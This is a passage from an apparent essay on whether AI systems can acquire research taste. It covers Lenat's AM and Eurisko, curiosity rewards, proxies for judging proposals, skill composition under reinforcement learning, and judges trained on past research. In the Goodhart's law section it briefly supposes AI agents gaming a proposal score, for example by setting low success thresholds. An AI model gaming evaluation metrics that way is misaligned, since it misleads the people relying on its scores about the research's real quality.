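Lenat called such rules "compiled hindsight". He argued that they work as long as similar situations call for similar actions, and that this assumption fails at the borders between fields. For example, drawing a diagram is an excellent way to guess whether a conjecture in plane geometry is true, but a poor way in real analysis, because people draw smooth curves and many functions aren't smooth. This is the concept shift described in the previous section, in which the same evidence ("it holds in the diagram") should lead to a different judgement in the new field.

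Haase found another cause in a rule called CANONIZE, which took AM from sets to numbers by replacing every list with a standard list of the same length. Lenat named these standard lists "Numbers". The rule never worked again, because it could recognise only a few ways of grouping lists and its own output had no structure left to group. Haase concluded that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its new concepts as material for further discoveries.

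### Eurisko and the later explanations

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated its rules as concepts that other rules could examine and rewrite, and gave concepts worth scores between 0 and 1,000 that changed with experience. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* describes the program's most famous success, in a war game where players design fleets of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts about the game by hand, and Eurisko then simulated battles, which gave it an easy way to test its judgments that AM had lacked. The worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 as the simulations showed that ships could carry enough armour to be immune to them. Eurisko's fleet won a national tournament in 1981. The next year's tournament had new rules that cancelled most of the fleet's unusual features, and Eurisko won again with a different design.

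Revising rules was much harder than revising fleets. Small edits to a rule's code nearly always made it useless, which led Lenat to a new explanation of AM's success. AM stored concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language that fits mathematics so closely that a small edit to one useful definition often gives another. Lisp does not fit rules of thumb this closely, so Lenat designed a language that spread each rule across dozens of slots, where edits were more likely to make sense. Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that representation plays a crucial role in forming theories.

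Critics doubted that anyone knew why Lenat's program AM had worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, counted three successive explanations from Lenat and his co-authors, none of which had been rigorously tested. They first blamed AM's failure on missing rules, then stressed representation, and finally held that such programs need a large share of everyday human knowledge.

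Dietterich suggested instead that AM's basic operations generated a space so full of interesting mathematics that even a blind search would find some. He cited a program by Weimin Shen that found addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by brute force. If Dietterich was right, AM's discoveries are weak evidence that its rules for judging interest helped, because a program without them might have made many of the same discoveries. A test of taste therefore needs a comparison with blind search.

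### Rewards for curiosity

An expert has to write new rules by hand for each field. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has produced more general measures of what to explore. The external reward may be rare, for example when an agent scores only by leaving a maze, so engineers add an internal reward for exploring.

The simplest internal reward is prediction error. The agent predicts its next observation ŝ, then sees the real one, s, and earns

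r = ‖s − ŝ‖².

A novelty reward instead favours situations the agent has rarely met. It might pay 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to situation s. Learning progress pays for improvement:

r = earlier prediction error − recent prediction error.

Rewarding prediction error has a well-known failure called the noisy television. If a maze contains a screen that shows random static, the agent can get more reward by watching it than by exploring, because it never learns to predict static. Suppose the screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a nearby corridor follows a pattern that the agent can learn. The best prediction for the screen is 0.5, so its squared error stays at 0.25. In the corridor, the error might start at 0.25 and fall to 0.01. From then on, the reward for prediction error is 25 times as high at the screen as in the corridor. A reward for learning progress would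 total 0 at the screen and 0.24 in the corridor. A novelty reward would eventually fade for this screen, which has only two states, but not for one that shows a different random picture every time.

A system that is good at noticing anomalies could waste its whole budget on random variation. For example, if a small model's score swings widely with the random numbers used to start its training, every run is surprising, but after the first few, another run teaches little.

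Learning progress avoids this trap but has two drawbacks as a substitute for taste. An agent can measure progress only after some practice, so a research system would have to run experiments in a direction before it could estimate whether they were worth running. The measure also does not account for importance, so an agent can score well by making steady progress on small variations of one unimportant task.

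### Language models as judges of interest

*OMNI* (2023) addressed the second drawback by using a language model to judge which learnable tasks were also interesting. The idea was that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may have absorbed a sense of what is interesting, even though nobody can define it precisely. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), generates new tasks together with the code for their environments. A model then compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive to judge whether it is different in an interesting way. This separate check is useful because judging a task is often easier than inventing a good one, and because the model that invents tasks can't read the whole archive at once.

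In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) used language models to write short programs that score how interesting a mathematical concept is, a job Lenat had done by hand. Like AM, their system builds new concepts and conjectures from old ones with a fixed set of operations. Each scoring program guides a series of 60-second explorations and is graded by the average number of items it finds from a list of 180 concepts and results based on a number-theory textbook. The language model is then given the best programs to try to improve on.

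| How the system chose what to explore | Textbook items found per run, starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.4 |
| Hand-written measure of novelty | 5.1 |
| Programs that GPT-4o wrote without feedback (average) | 6.5 |
| Hand-written measure of simplicity | 8.6 |
| Programs evolved with feedback | 22.4 |
| The same, with a library of reusable parts | 24.0 |

Random exploration did badly, so the measure of interest mattered in this setting, although Dietterich suspected that it did not in AM. Novelty was barely better than chance. Most of the improvement came from feedback. Without it, a model's own measure of interest did worse than a simple preference for short constructions. The results in the last two rows are too close to distinguish, given how much the runs varied.

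The evolved programs still had some of AM's problems. They rated the concept of equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant statements. By the time the system reached the primes, it had so many concepts that it struggled to do anything useful with them. The feedback also came from a textbook, so the programs learned to find mathematics that people already valued.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, notes that systems like *OMNI* rely on a model's verdict without comparing it with what people select, and makes that comparison for theorems. The main source is Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main results of each file. Gangloff describes each theorem x by a set of features φ(x), such as the length of its proof and how many subfields the proof draws on, and scores it by a weighted sum:

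I(x) = w · φ(x).

Gangloff fits the weights w to the contributors' choices. In pairs of theorems from the same subfield, only one of which was a listed main result, the resulting score ranked the main result higher 78% of the time. A language model given only the statements did so 76% of the time, and combining the two raised this to 81%. The ratio of proof length to statement length, which some systems use as their only measure, reached 69%. High-scoring theorems had long proofs relative to their statements, built on a deep chain of earlier results and were far from what was already known.

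The fitted weights are evidence about whether taste is specific to a field. Weights fitted to a single subfield predicted its main results slightly worse than weights fitted to all subfields together. In Metamath, a separate library with a different logic, the Mathlib weights picked out entries from a list of 100 famous theorems almost as well as Metamath's own weights did (77% against 78%). But they did worse than chance on Metamath results named after something other than a person, which are mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law.

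Gangloff's test is easier than choosing what to work on, because many of the best features come from the finished proof, which doesn't exist yet when someone is deciding which conjecture to attack. In ordinary mathematics papers, features of the statement alone identified the results that authors highlighted in their introductions only 53% of the time, though a language-model judge reached 67%.

The features also failed at finer choices. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of real theorems, such as weaker or more specialised versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features identified the original in 33% of groups, against 21% for a random pick, and even this small advantage didn't extend to new types of variant. Definitions were harder still, and weights learned from theorems were close to useless for them (52%). Weights fitted to definitions reached only 61%,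 while counting later uses of each definition reached 68%. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use.

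## Can separate skills combine to judge an unfamiliar direction?

Each of the seven proxy skills can mislead on its own, but a system that combines several might be able to judge a direction unlike anything in its training data, as long as each separate question about that direction is familiar. Suppose that judging a proposal takes four skills: checking the design, recognising how new the idea is, estimating the cost, and estimating how much the result would teach. If each skill has to handle ten kinds of case, such as ten types of design or ten types of equipment, proposals can combine these in 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 ways. A system that learned every combination separately would need at least 10,000 examples, and few fields have that many experiments with trustworthy verdicts. A system that learned each skill by itself could manage with about 40 examples, one for each kind of case.

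A fifth skill would raise the number of combinations to 100,000 but the number of cases only to 50. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) also recommends, on theoretical grounds, learning the basic skills from simple examples and then learning to combine them from a few composite ones.

This saving depends on three conditions. The first is that the parts keep their meaning in the new domain. A way of estimating how long work will take, learned from computing jobs, will probably work for a new kind of computing job, but not in a field where most of the time is a two-year wait for a telescope.

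The system also has to learn the skills as separate parts. If every experiment in its training data with a careful baseline also had a large budget, it may have learned to recognise "careful and expensive" as a single quality and could then misjudge a careful experiment that is cheap.

Finally, the system has to know how to combine the parts. Soundness behaves more like a multiplier, because an experiment that can't test its hypothesis is worth little however new it is. If every pair of skills can interact in its own way, the system has 600 things to learn (100 combinations of settings for each of six pairs) instead of the 40 it would have if value were a simple sum. If all four skills can interact in arbitrary ways, the number is back to 10,000.

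### Averaging several imperfect proxies

Even a crude combination can help, because the errors of different proxies partly cancel. Put true value and all the proxy scores on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that each of k proxies has a correlation of r with true value, and that the errors of any two proxies have a correlation of c. The correlation between true value and the average of the proxies is then

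R = r / √( r² + (1 − r²)(1 + (k − 1)c) / k ).

With five proxies, r = 0.3 and independent errors (c = 0), this gives 0.3 / √(0.09 + 0.182), or about 0.58.

Suppose we score 100 proposals and choose the one with the highest score. If scores and true values follow a normal distribution, the chosen proposal's score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and its true value is on average 2.5 × R standard deviations above the mean.

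| Proxies in the score | Correlation with true value | Gain from the best of 100, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a correlation of 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Five, independent errors | 0.58 | 1.44 |
| Five, errors that correlate 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Five, identical errors | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Five in a new domain, all down to 0.1, independent errors | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Five in a new domain, two down to 0, independent errors | 0.38 | 0.96 |
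| Five in a new domain, two reversed to −0.3, independent errors | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Using five proxies instead of one nearly doubles the gain if their errors are independent, but adds nothing if they all make the same errors. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If one language model supplies all five scores, it may give a fluent and confident proposal higher marks for soundness, novelty and feasibility alike. When errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of proxies can't raise the combined score's correlation with the target above 0.41, which two proxies with independent errors already reach. So it makes sense to look for proxies trained on different kinds of data, such as experiment logs and citation records, before adding more scores from the same model.

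The last three rows show what can happen in an unfamiliar field. If every proxy gets weaker, the average is still better than any one of them. If two stop working, they add noise, and the other three would score higher alone (0.48). Reversed proxies are much worse, and with two out of five reversed, the combined score is less useful than a single good proxy. Citation counts, for example, might reverse in a field whose most popular methods have just stopped working. So for a system entering a new field, identifying which proxies still point in the right direction matters more than having many of them.

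### Goodhart's law

The table assumes that nobody wrote the proposals with the score in mind. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose researchers or AI agents revise their proposals to raise the score without improving the research. If every score rose by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change. But some will revise more than others, and the uneven boosts act as extra noise. If the boosts have b times the standard deviation of the original score and are unrelated to value, the correlation becomes R / √(1 + b²). With b = 2, the 0.58 from five good proxies falls to 0.26, which is lower than the correlation from a single proxy that nobody has targeted.

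Searching through more proposals can also make the choice worse. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 has a feature that earns it the top score, although its true value is only average. In a batch of 100, the chance of at least one such proposal is 9.5%, and the expected gain over an average proposal is about 1.3 standard deviations. In a batch of 1,000, the chance rises to 63% and the gain falls to about 0.7. In a batch of 10,000, at least one such proposal is almost certain, so the gain is practically zero. An AI system that can write thousands of proposals overnight is more exposed to this problem than a human group that writes ten.

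Some revisions raise the score by making the research worse. A system rewarded for predicted success, for example, would learn to set low thresholds like some of those in Kanke's study. *TastyBench* measures good research by how quickly papers gather citations, and it acknowledges that this measure may be flawed even for papers that nobody optimised against it. A partial defence is to leave one proxy out of the score and track it separately. If the score keeps rising while that proxy stays flat, the revisions are probably improving little besides the score.

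### Do networks learn skills as separate parts?

*Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025) describes an experiment that amounts to a small version of the 40-case argument. Its tasks resemble ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles about transforming grids of coloured pixels. The grid contains an object with one of two shapes and one of two colours, and the network has to move it in one of two directions, which makes eight combinations. The training data covered four of them, a starting combination and the three that differ from it in one respect, so every shape, colour and direction appeared in training. Of the other four combinations, three differ from the nearest training case in one respect and one differs in two.

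Three standard types of network learned the four training combinations almost perfectly. On the three nearer combinations, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) got about 40% of the images exactly right, and the other two networks got at most 10%. On the farthest combination, none of the three produced a correct image.

A fourth network, which the researchers had designed to copy whole rows and columns of pixels, scored 100% on the farthest combination. But it also failed when the task was to rotate the object instead of moving it. The researchers could see which pixels it copied where, and it was copying blocks of rows and columns rather than treating the object as a unit. It had succeeded because its design happened to suit the test. Good results on unfamiliar combinations therefore don't prove that a system has learned reusable parts. A research judge might also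 do well in one new field because of something peculiar to that field, and testing it in several fields would help rule this out.

These networks had about five million parameters and trained only on the puzzles, so their failures are weak evidence about large language models. Broad training seems to help with skills that build on each other. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on artificial problems in which the harder ones depend on simpler ones. Networks trained on the full range did much better than those trained only on the harder problems, which failed or learned very slowly.

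Michaud and his co-authors also tried to isolate a single skill in a trained network by removing the neurons that mattered least to it. This worked poorly because the skills overlapped and each was spread over much of the network. Adding a training penalty that pushed each skill into fewer neurons let them separate the skills more cleanly.

This overlap matters for taste because further training on one proxy could disturb another, and because proxies that share neurons may share errors. Engineers can avoid much of the problem by training a separate model for each proxy. The models then share no neurons, though they may still make related errors if they learned from similar data. How to combine their outputs remains an open question.

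### Does reinforcement learning teach models to combine skills?

A model that has learned separate skills may not be able to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels or repeating it. They gave the functions meaningless names so that a language model couldn't guess what they did. They first taught all 25 to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one at a time. They then trained copies of the model in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions that they had left out of this second stage.

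| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

More practice on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90% but taught it almost nothing about combining them. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions did teach it to combine them, and the ability partly extended to triples, which it had never practised. Before this training, the model ignored one of the functions in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. Afterwards it never did, and most of its remaining errors came from misapplying a single function.

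*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect with problems made by joining existing ones. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the original problems solved 40% of three-part problems, compared with 69% for one trained on two-part problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They removed every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a longer variant of it, and a model trained on the rest still learned to produce these forms. It had more trouble when it had to commit to an operation before working out a complicated expression after it, as in A/(B − C/D). Planning research often involves this kind of commitment, because a researcher has to choose a direction before working out most of the steps.

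Other experiments were less encouraging. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The models got better at each skill but showed only limited improvement on problems that needed both, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because the training never rewarded the models for combining skills.

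*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found that rewarding a model for combining skills may not be enough either. The researchers taught a small model to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. The model improved substantially if its earlier training had included some two-part chains, but otherwise not at all, even though it had every skill the chains required.

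*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile these findings. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, so it has nothing to strengthen if a model never produces a correct combination. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. All three could perform each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Qu then gave some copies of the models a few worked examples of combinations before reinforcement learning. The table gives the average success rate per attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

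| Worked combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The exception in the first row fits the explanation, because Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, so there were some correct solutions to reward. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning builds complete procedures from weak fragments, and that exposure to isolated facts doesn't supply those fragments.

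Another of Qu's results complicates the idea of learning parts first. Qu trained some models on one of the two operations only through 300 worked examples that combined it with the other. These models almost always failed when tested on that operation alone, but they could use it in some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning raised their success rate to between 17% and 40%. Testing skills separately can therefore miss a skill that a model can use only in combination with others.

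In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models either on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on sequences improved or preserved performance on single operations, but training on single operations didn't reliably help with sequences. The gap was widest for tasks where several lines of calculation had to merge at the end. Models that had practised only the separate steps scored near perfect on those steps but close to zero on long versions of the whole task. A small trial with requests to software tools showed the same asymmetry.

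Their theory explains part of this. If ε is the error rate on single steps and T is the number of steps, then

chance of failure ≤ C × ε,

where C measures how poorly the practice cases cover the situations that arise in the full task. C is normally at least T, so with 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the best guarantee is a failure rate of no more than 20%. If one of those situations is ten times rarer in practice than in the full task, C is at least 200 and the guarantee is worthless. When lines of calculation merge, the model may face situations that practice on single steps never contains, and then even a perfect record on the steps guarantees nothing. Judging a proposal has this merging structure, since separate estimates of soundness, novelty and cost have to come together in one verdict.

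These experiments are evidence against the simplest modular approach, in which engineers train only the proxies and expect taste to appear. They are compatible with also training on some examples of whole judgments. In Qu's toy task, 100 to 300 such examples were enough. Nobody knows how many a research judge would need, and each one requires a verdict on a complete proposal, which is much harder to obtain than the answer to a string puzzle.

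### Does combining skills already require taste?

Suppose separate skills judge one proposal to be novel and cheap but doubtful in design, and another to be sound but expensive and a little dull. Somebody still has to combine these judgments into an overall verdict. According to one objection, combining them is research taste, so the modular approach explains only the easy parts and leaves taste itself unexplained. The essay *Research is exploration* gives this objection some support, since it denies that taste is a generic capacity and attributes it to contact with the world.

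The objection is weaker than it looks if combining just means choosing weights. Suppose five proxies with independent errors have correlations of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with true value. The best possible weights give a combined correlation of 0.63. Equal weights give 0.58, so a system that can't tell which proxies are better still gets most of the benefit, provided each proxy correlates positively with true value. Some combinations also follow from general principles, such as the formula for value of information.

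But someone still has to estimate the numbers that go into the formula and notice when a proxy has reversed. Gangloff's weights for theorems, for example, did worse than chance on one group of results in a second library, and this could not be seen from the weights themselves.

Defenders of modularity can reply that noticing such things depends on general reasoning, which a system could learn elsewhere. *You can't skip exploration* acknowledges that reasoning and a good model of the world can augment taste. There is also experimental evidence that the ability to combine skills can transfer between tasks. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills of Countdown, and it solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions, with no further practice at Countdown, it solved 35%. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this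 only to about 20%. The model still needed skills specific to Countdown, since one that had learned to combine string functions but lacked the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, found similar transfer on more realistic tasks. A harness is the program around a language model that controls what the model reads and which tools it can use. In their harness, a main model writes code that splits a large task into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh copy of a model. Each copy gets a short question of a familiar kind, even when the whole task is unfamiliar. The researchers trained the main model to find texts with similar writing styles, and it also got better at finding similar mathematical problems. The same language model without a harness improved on the first task but transferred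 poorly to the second.

A research judge could work this way, with separate calls to check a proposal's design, search the literature and estimate the cost. But the researchers chose pairs of tasks that could be solved by a shared method, and it is uncertain whether research in different fields shares one. Their approach also relies on accurate answers to the small questions, and the models that Ho and colleagues tested were unreliable at judging whether a design is sound, which is one of those questions.

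The transfer experiments are also limited as evidence about taste, because their tasks supply either an explicit rule or a quick check, and a researcher weighing novelty against cost has neither. In the string problems, the question states which functions to apply and in what order. In Countdown, the player chooses the operations, which is closer to research, but can check at once whether the result equals the target. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained on sequences improved only modestly on tasks that also needed new skills.

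An experiment could help decide between the objection and the reply. Researchers could give a system separate scores for soundness, novelty, cost and expected learning in several fields, train it to combine them into a verdict, and freeze it. They would then compare its choices in a new field with those of a second system trained on results from that field to combine the same scores. If the frozen system did about as well, combining the scores would be a general skill. If it did much worse even though the separate scores were still accurate, the objection would be right that an important part of taste lies in how the scores are combined and has to be learned from experience in the field.

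## Does judgment trained on past research transfer to new research?

String puzzles and number games test whether a model can combine skills, but the thesis is about research. Several groups have trained models on research, usually on pairs of ideas or papers labelled by which did better. How much a good score means depends on what the researchers held out of the training data.

### Forecasting which of two ideas will work

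In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and asked it to predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and scores from papers at leading AI conferences, and compared ideas only within the same paper because results from different papers may reflect different experimental settings. The idea that won on more benchmarks counted as better, and the researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. A language model summarised each idea without its results, and annotators checked the test examples against the original papers.

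Their main model was GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024. They trained it further on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and tested it on 1,585 others. Each test pair included at least one idea published after that date, but the other could be an old baseline. They held out about a year of research but no entire field, so the topics were familiar.

The system also searched the literature before answering. It wrote a query, retrieved 15 papers from before June 2024, summarised them and discarded the irrelevant ones, repeating this until it judged it had enough. On 600 test pairs, untrained GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% with no search, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of full papers. Abstracts alone made it favour older ideas.

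The trained system scored 77% on the full test set. Untrained GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with the same search tool, and the other leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, also did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that answered by coin toss each time would score 25%, so a model that scores near 50% may have some knowledge but answer inconsistently. Part of the gain from training may therefore be greater consistency. But a consistent model with no knowledge would score only about 50%, so the trained model must have learned something about which ideas work.

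The researchers also recruited 25 experts in language processing and gave them 45 difficult pairs. Five experts with a relevant background judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Relying on the best expert for each topic, chosen after the fact, would have given 27 correct answers. The task is hard for specialists, but 45 pairs are too few to measure the system's advantage precisely.

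A model could do well on such a test by favouring ideas that sound like winners. To check for this, the researchers added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which barely affected accuracy. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea. Across the 289 they kept, accuracy averaged 81.3% when the shortcut favoured the winner and 68.5% when it favoured the loser. The system may rely on such shortcuts a little, but no single one explains its accuracy.

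The test closest to real use involved 35 unpublished ideas for new ways of prompting language models, half written by an AI system and half by human experts. Researchers had already implemented the ideas for another study, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and removed ties. The system being tested correctly picked the better method in 21 of the remaining 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always choosing the baseline might also have worked well, but the study doesn't report how often the baseline won.

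This small test has the advantage that the researchers carried out the ideas whether or not they worked, whereas authors seldom publish a new method that loses to its baselines. If the system had partly learned what successful published methods look like, its accuracy should fall on such a set, as it did. But with so few pairs, the fall could also be chance.

### Later models on similar tasks

General-purpose models have since improved on tasks of this kind. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. GPT-5 picked the better method 61.1% of the time without special training. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 77.1% after training on the pairs.

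That 77.1% can't be compared directly with the earlier 77%. Mule and colleagues split the ideas from each period between training and testing, so their main test has new ideas but familiar years and leaderboards. They also compared scores across papers, where settings can differ, which the earlier study avoided. They then ran harder tests on two other sets. One has 705 pairs from outside language processing, on tasks such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with papers from 2024 or later. The other has 1,750 pairs and was built separately by the earlier group. They report that the training transferred to both sets, so the model had learned more than patterns specific to the leaderboards it was trained on.

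### Judges trained on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, by Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), has the widest range of transfer tests. They trained a model on 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and a similar date, but one had clearly more citations. The model read the titles, abstracts and dates, wrote out its reasoning, and was rewarded if it picked the more cited paper. In the tests, as in the earlier study, an answer counted only if the model picked the same paper when the two were shown in the opposite order.

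The table gives accuracy for their largest Qwen3 model, which has 30 billion parameters.

| What was new in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The papers only | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| The year (papers from 2025) | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| The field (biology preprints) | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| The measure (referees' scores) | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| The measure (online attention) | 78.1% | 86.3% |

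The training helped in every case, but some tests were easier than they look. The test on referees' scores paired submissions from the top tenth of a conference with submissions from the bottom tenth, leaving out those in between. The gain in biology was nine more correct answers out of 160.

Tong and colleagues also trained separate models on computer science papers alone and tested them on other subjects. These are the results for the same Qwen3 model.

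| Test papers | Untrained | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| Other fields | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% |

Training on computer science pairs alone, only about a tenth of the total, gave nearly the full benefit within computer science, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain why the benefit was smaller in other fields. In physics, the model gained 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 after training on all fields, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to a field. But a 32-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family scored almost the same on physics after training on computer science alone (79.1%) as after training on everything (79.4%). How much of this judgment is general therefore seems to depend on the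 model, and the study doesn't explain why.

After training on all fields, the same two models did about equally well on papers from familiar years (81.5% for the older model and 82.7% for the newer one), but on papers from 2025 the older model scored 73.9% and the newer one 83.1%. The newer model came out in July 2025, so its original training data could have included some of the test papers. However, it still scored 81.4% on papers from September to December, after its release. A likelier reason for its lead is that it had more information about what researchers were working on in 2025, which means the K in V(K, p) was more recent.

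Wen and colleagues found something similar with GPT-3.5-turbo, whose knowledge ended in September 2021. The training that raised GPT-4.1 to 77% improved the older model only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that both its older knowledge and its weaker reasoning held it back. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the age of a model's knowledge, since newer models differ in many other ways. But a judge may need up-to-date knowledge even if the rules it learned from old papers still hold.

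Citation-trained judges also have an easier task than a researcher choosing what to do next. An abstract normally reports the results, so the judge is predicting how other researchers will receive finished work. Tong and colleagues came closer to the researcher's task by using a trained judge to reward a second model for the follow-up ideas it proposed. For 81.5% of the starting papers, three other language models preferred this model's ideas to those it proposed before training. Rewards from an untrained judge already gave 73.0%, so training the judge on citations added only 8.5 percentage points. The three models' preferences were also predictions of which idea would earn more citations, and nobody carried out any of the ideas.

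### Judges that read new results

A judge can also keep its parameters fixed and learn about a new problem from results in its context. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Research Preference Models*. Their research agent improves machine-learning programs by repeatedly changing the best one found so far. Normally it writes one change and runs it. With a preference model, it writes 15 candidate changes, the model compares them in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. The preference model is an ordinary language model that reads the candidates' plans and code, together with earlier programs and their scores.

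The researchers developed the system on 40 image, video and audio tasks and tested it on 20 text and tabular tasks. The type of data was new, but the tasks came from the same benchmark and the aim was always a higher score. Scores are on a scale from 0 (the worst result any agent achieved) to 1 (the best published result).

| How the agent chose the next program to run | Average score after 24 hours |
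|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Preference model reading plans, code and past scores | 0.711 |
| The same, with short pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running every candidate and keeping the best, without counting the extra time | 0.748 |

Reading alone achieved about 40% of the possible gain from better choices, and adding pilots raised this to about 70%. Both versions took roughly 15 hours to reach the random agent's final score. The differences were only just statistically significant, and the gain is an average across tasks, not an improvement on every task.

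The earlier development tests show why the pilots helped. For each of 1,000 pairs of candidates, the preference model had to pick the one that led to the better program. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 64.7% and 67.4% by reading alone, and a system that weighed all three models' reasoning scored 69.4%. Five minutes of pilot experiments raised accuracy to 78.5%, and four hours raised it to 84.0%. Even the five-minute pilots therefore improved accuracy more than combining the models' reasoning did. Pilots were less reliable when the model tested candidates on only part of the data, or removed a feature that the full program needed, such as its learning-rate schedule.

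This is mostly in-context learning, since the scores come from the new problem and showing the model more of them improved its choices. The results therefore suggest that a judge can work in a new setting without further training, but not that it can do so without scores from that setting.

### Learning from researchers' decisions

Most papers omit the choices that led to the result, so Gong, Gu and colleagues looked for those choices in Git histories, which record changes to a project's code (*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, 2026). They started with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and found 599 projects with a suitable history of changes before publication. A language model grouped these changes into 13,271 research decisions, such as adding a test on a new dataset or replacing part of the method.

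They then asked models to predict a project's next decision from its first one, two or three decisions. A language model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 by whether it concerned the same part of the project and the same kind of action as the team's actual decision. Exact settings didn't count, so predicting a batch size of 128 when the team chose 32 could still earn full marks.

An 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.03 before training. After imitating decisions from 125 projects it scored 1.20, and after reinforcement learning with the similarity score as its reward it scored 1.51. The test projects were new to the model, but they came from the same conference and years. For comparison, decisions that the researchers designed to be related but different averaged 2.39, so even the trained model's decisions usually differed from the team's.

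The order of decisions contained useful information. In a second experiment, a strong model wrote general advice based on the sequence of decisions in 19 projects, and a smaller model was given this advice for 134 other projects. The smaller model's average score rose from 1.33 to 1.62. Advice based only on the finished papers left the average at 1.33, and advice based on the same decisions in shuffled order raised it only to 1.35.

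However, predicting a decision is different from knowing whether it was a good one. About 12% of the decisions in the dataset were later abandoned and another 12% were replaced, but the reward did not account for this, so a model got full marks for correctly predicting a team's mistake. The advice includes an instruction to the smaller model not to predict whether a decision will survive. Much of the advice describes the usual order of work, for example that a team with a dataset but no way to score results will probably define a scoring method next.

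### The selective-labels problem

Adding outcomes to such records would help only partly, because a laboratory that considers five experiments and runs one learns nothing directly about the other four. This is the selective-labels problem, in which someone's decisions determine which outcomes the data contain. It also arises with bail, where a court can see whether a defendant commits a crime before trial only if a judge releases them.

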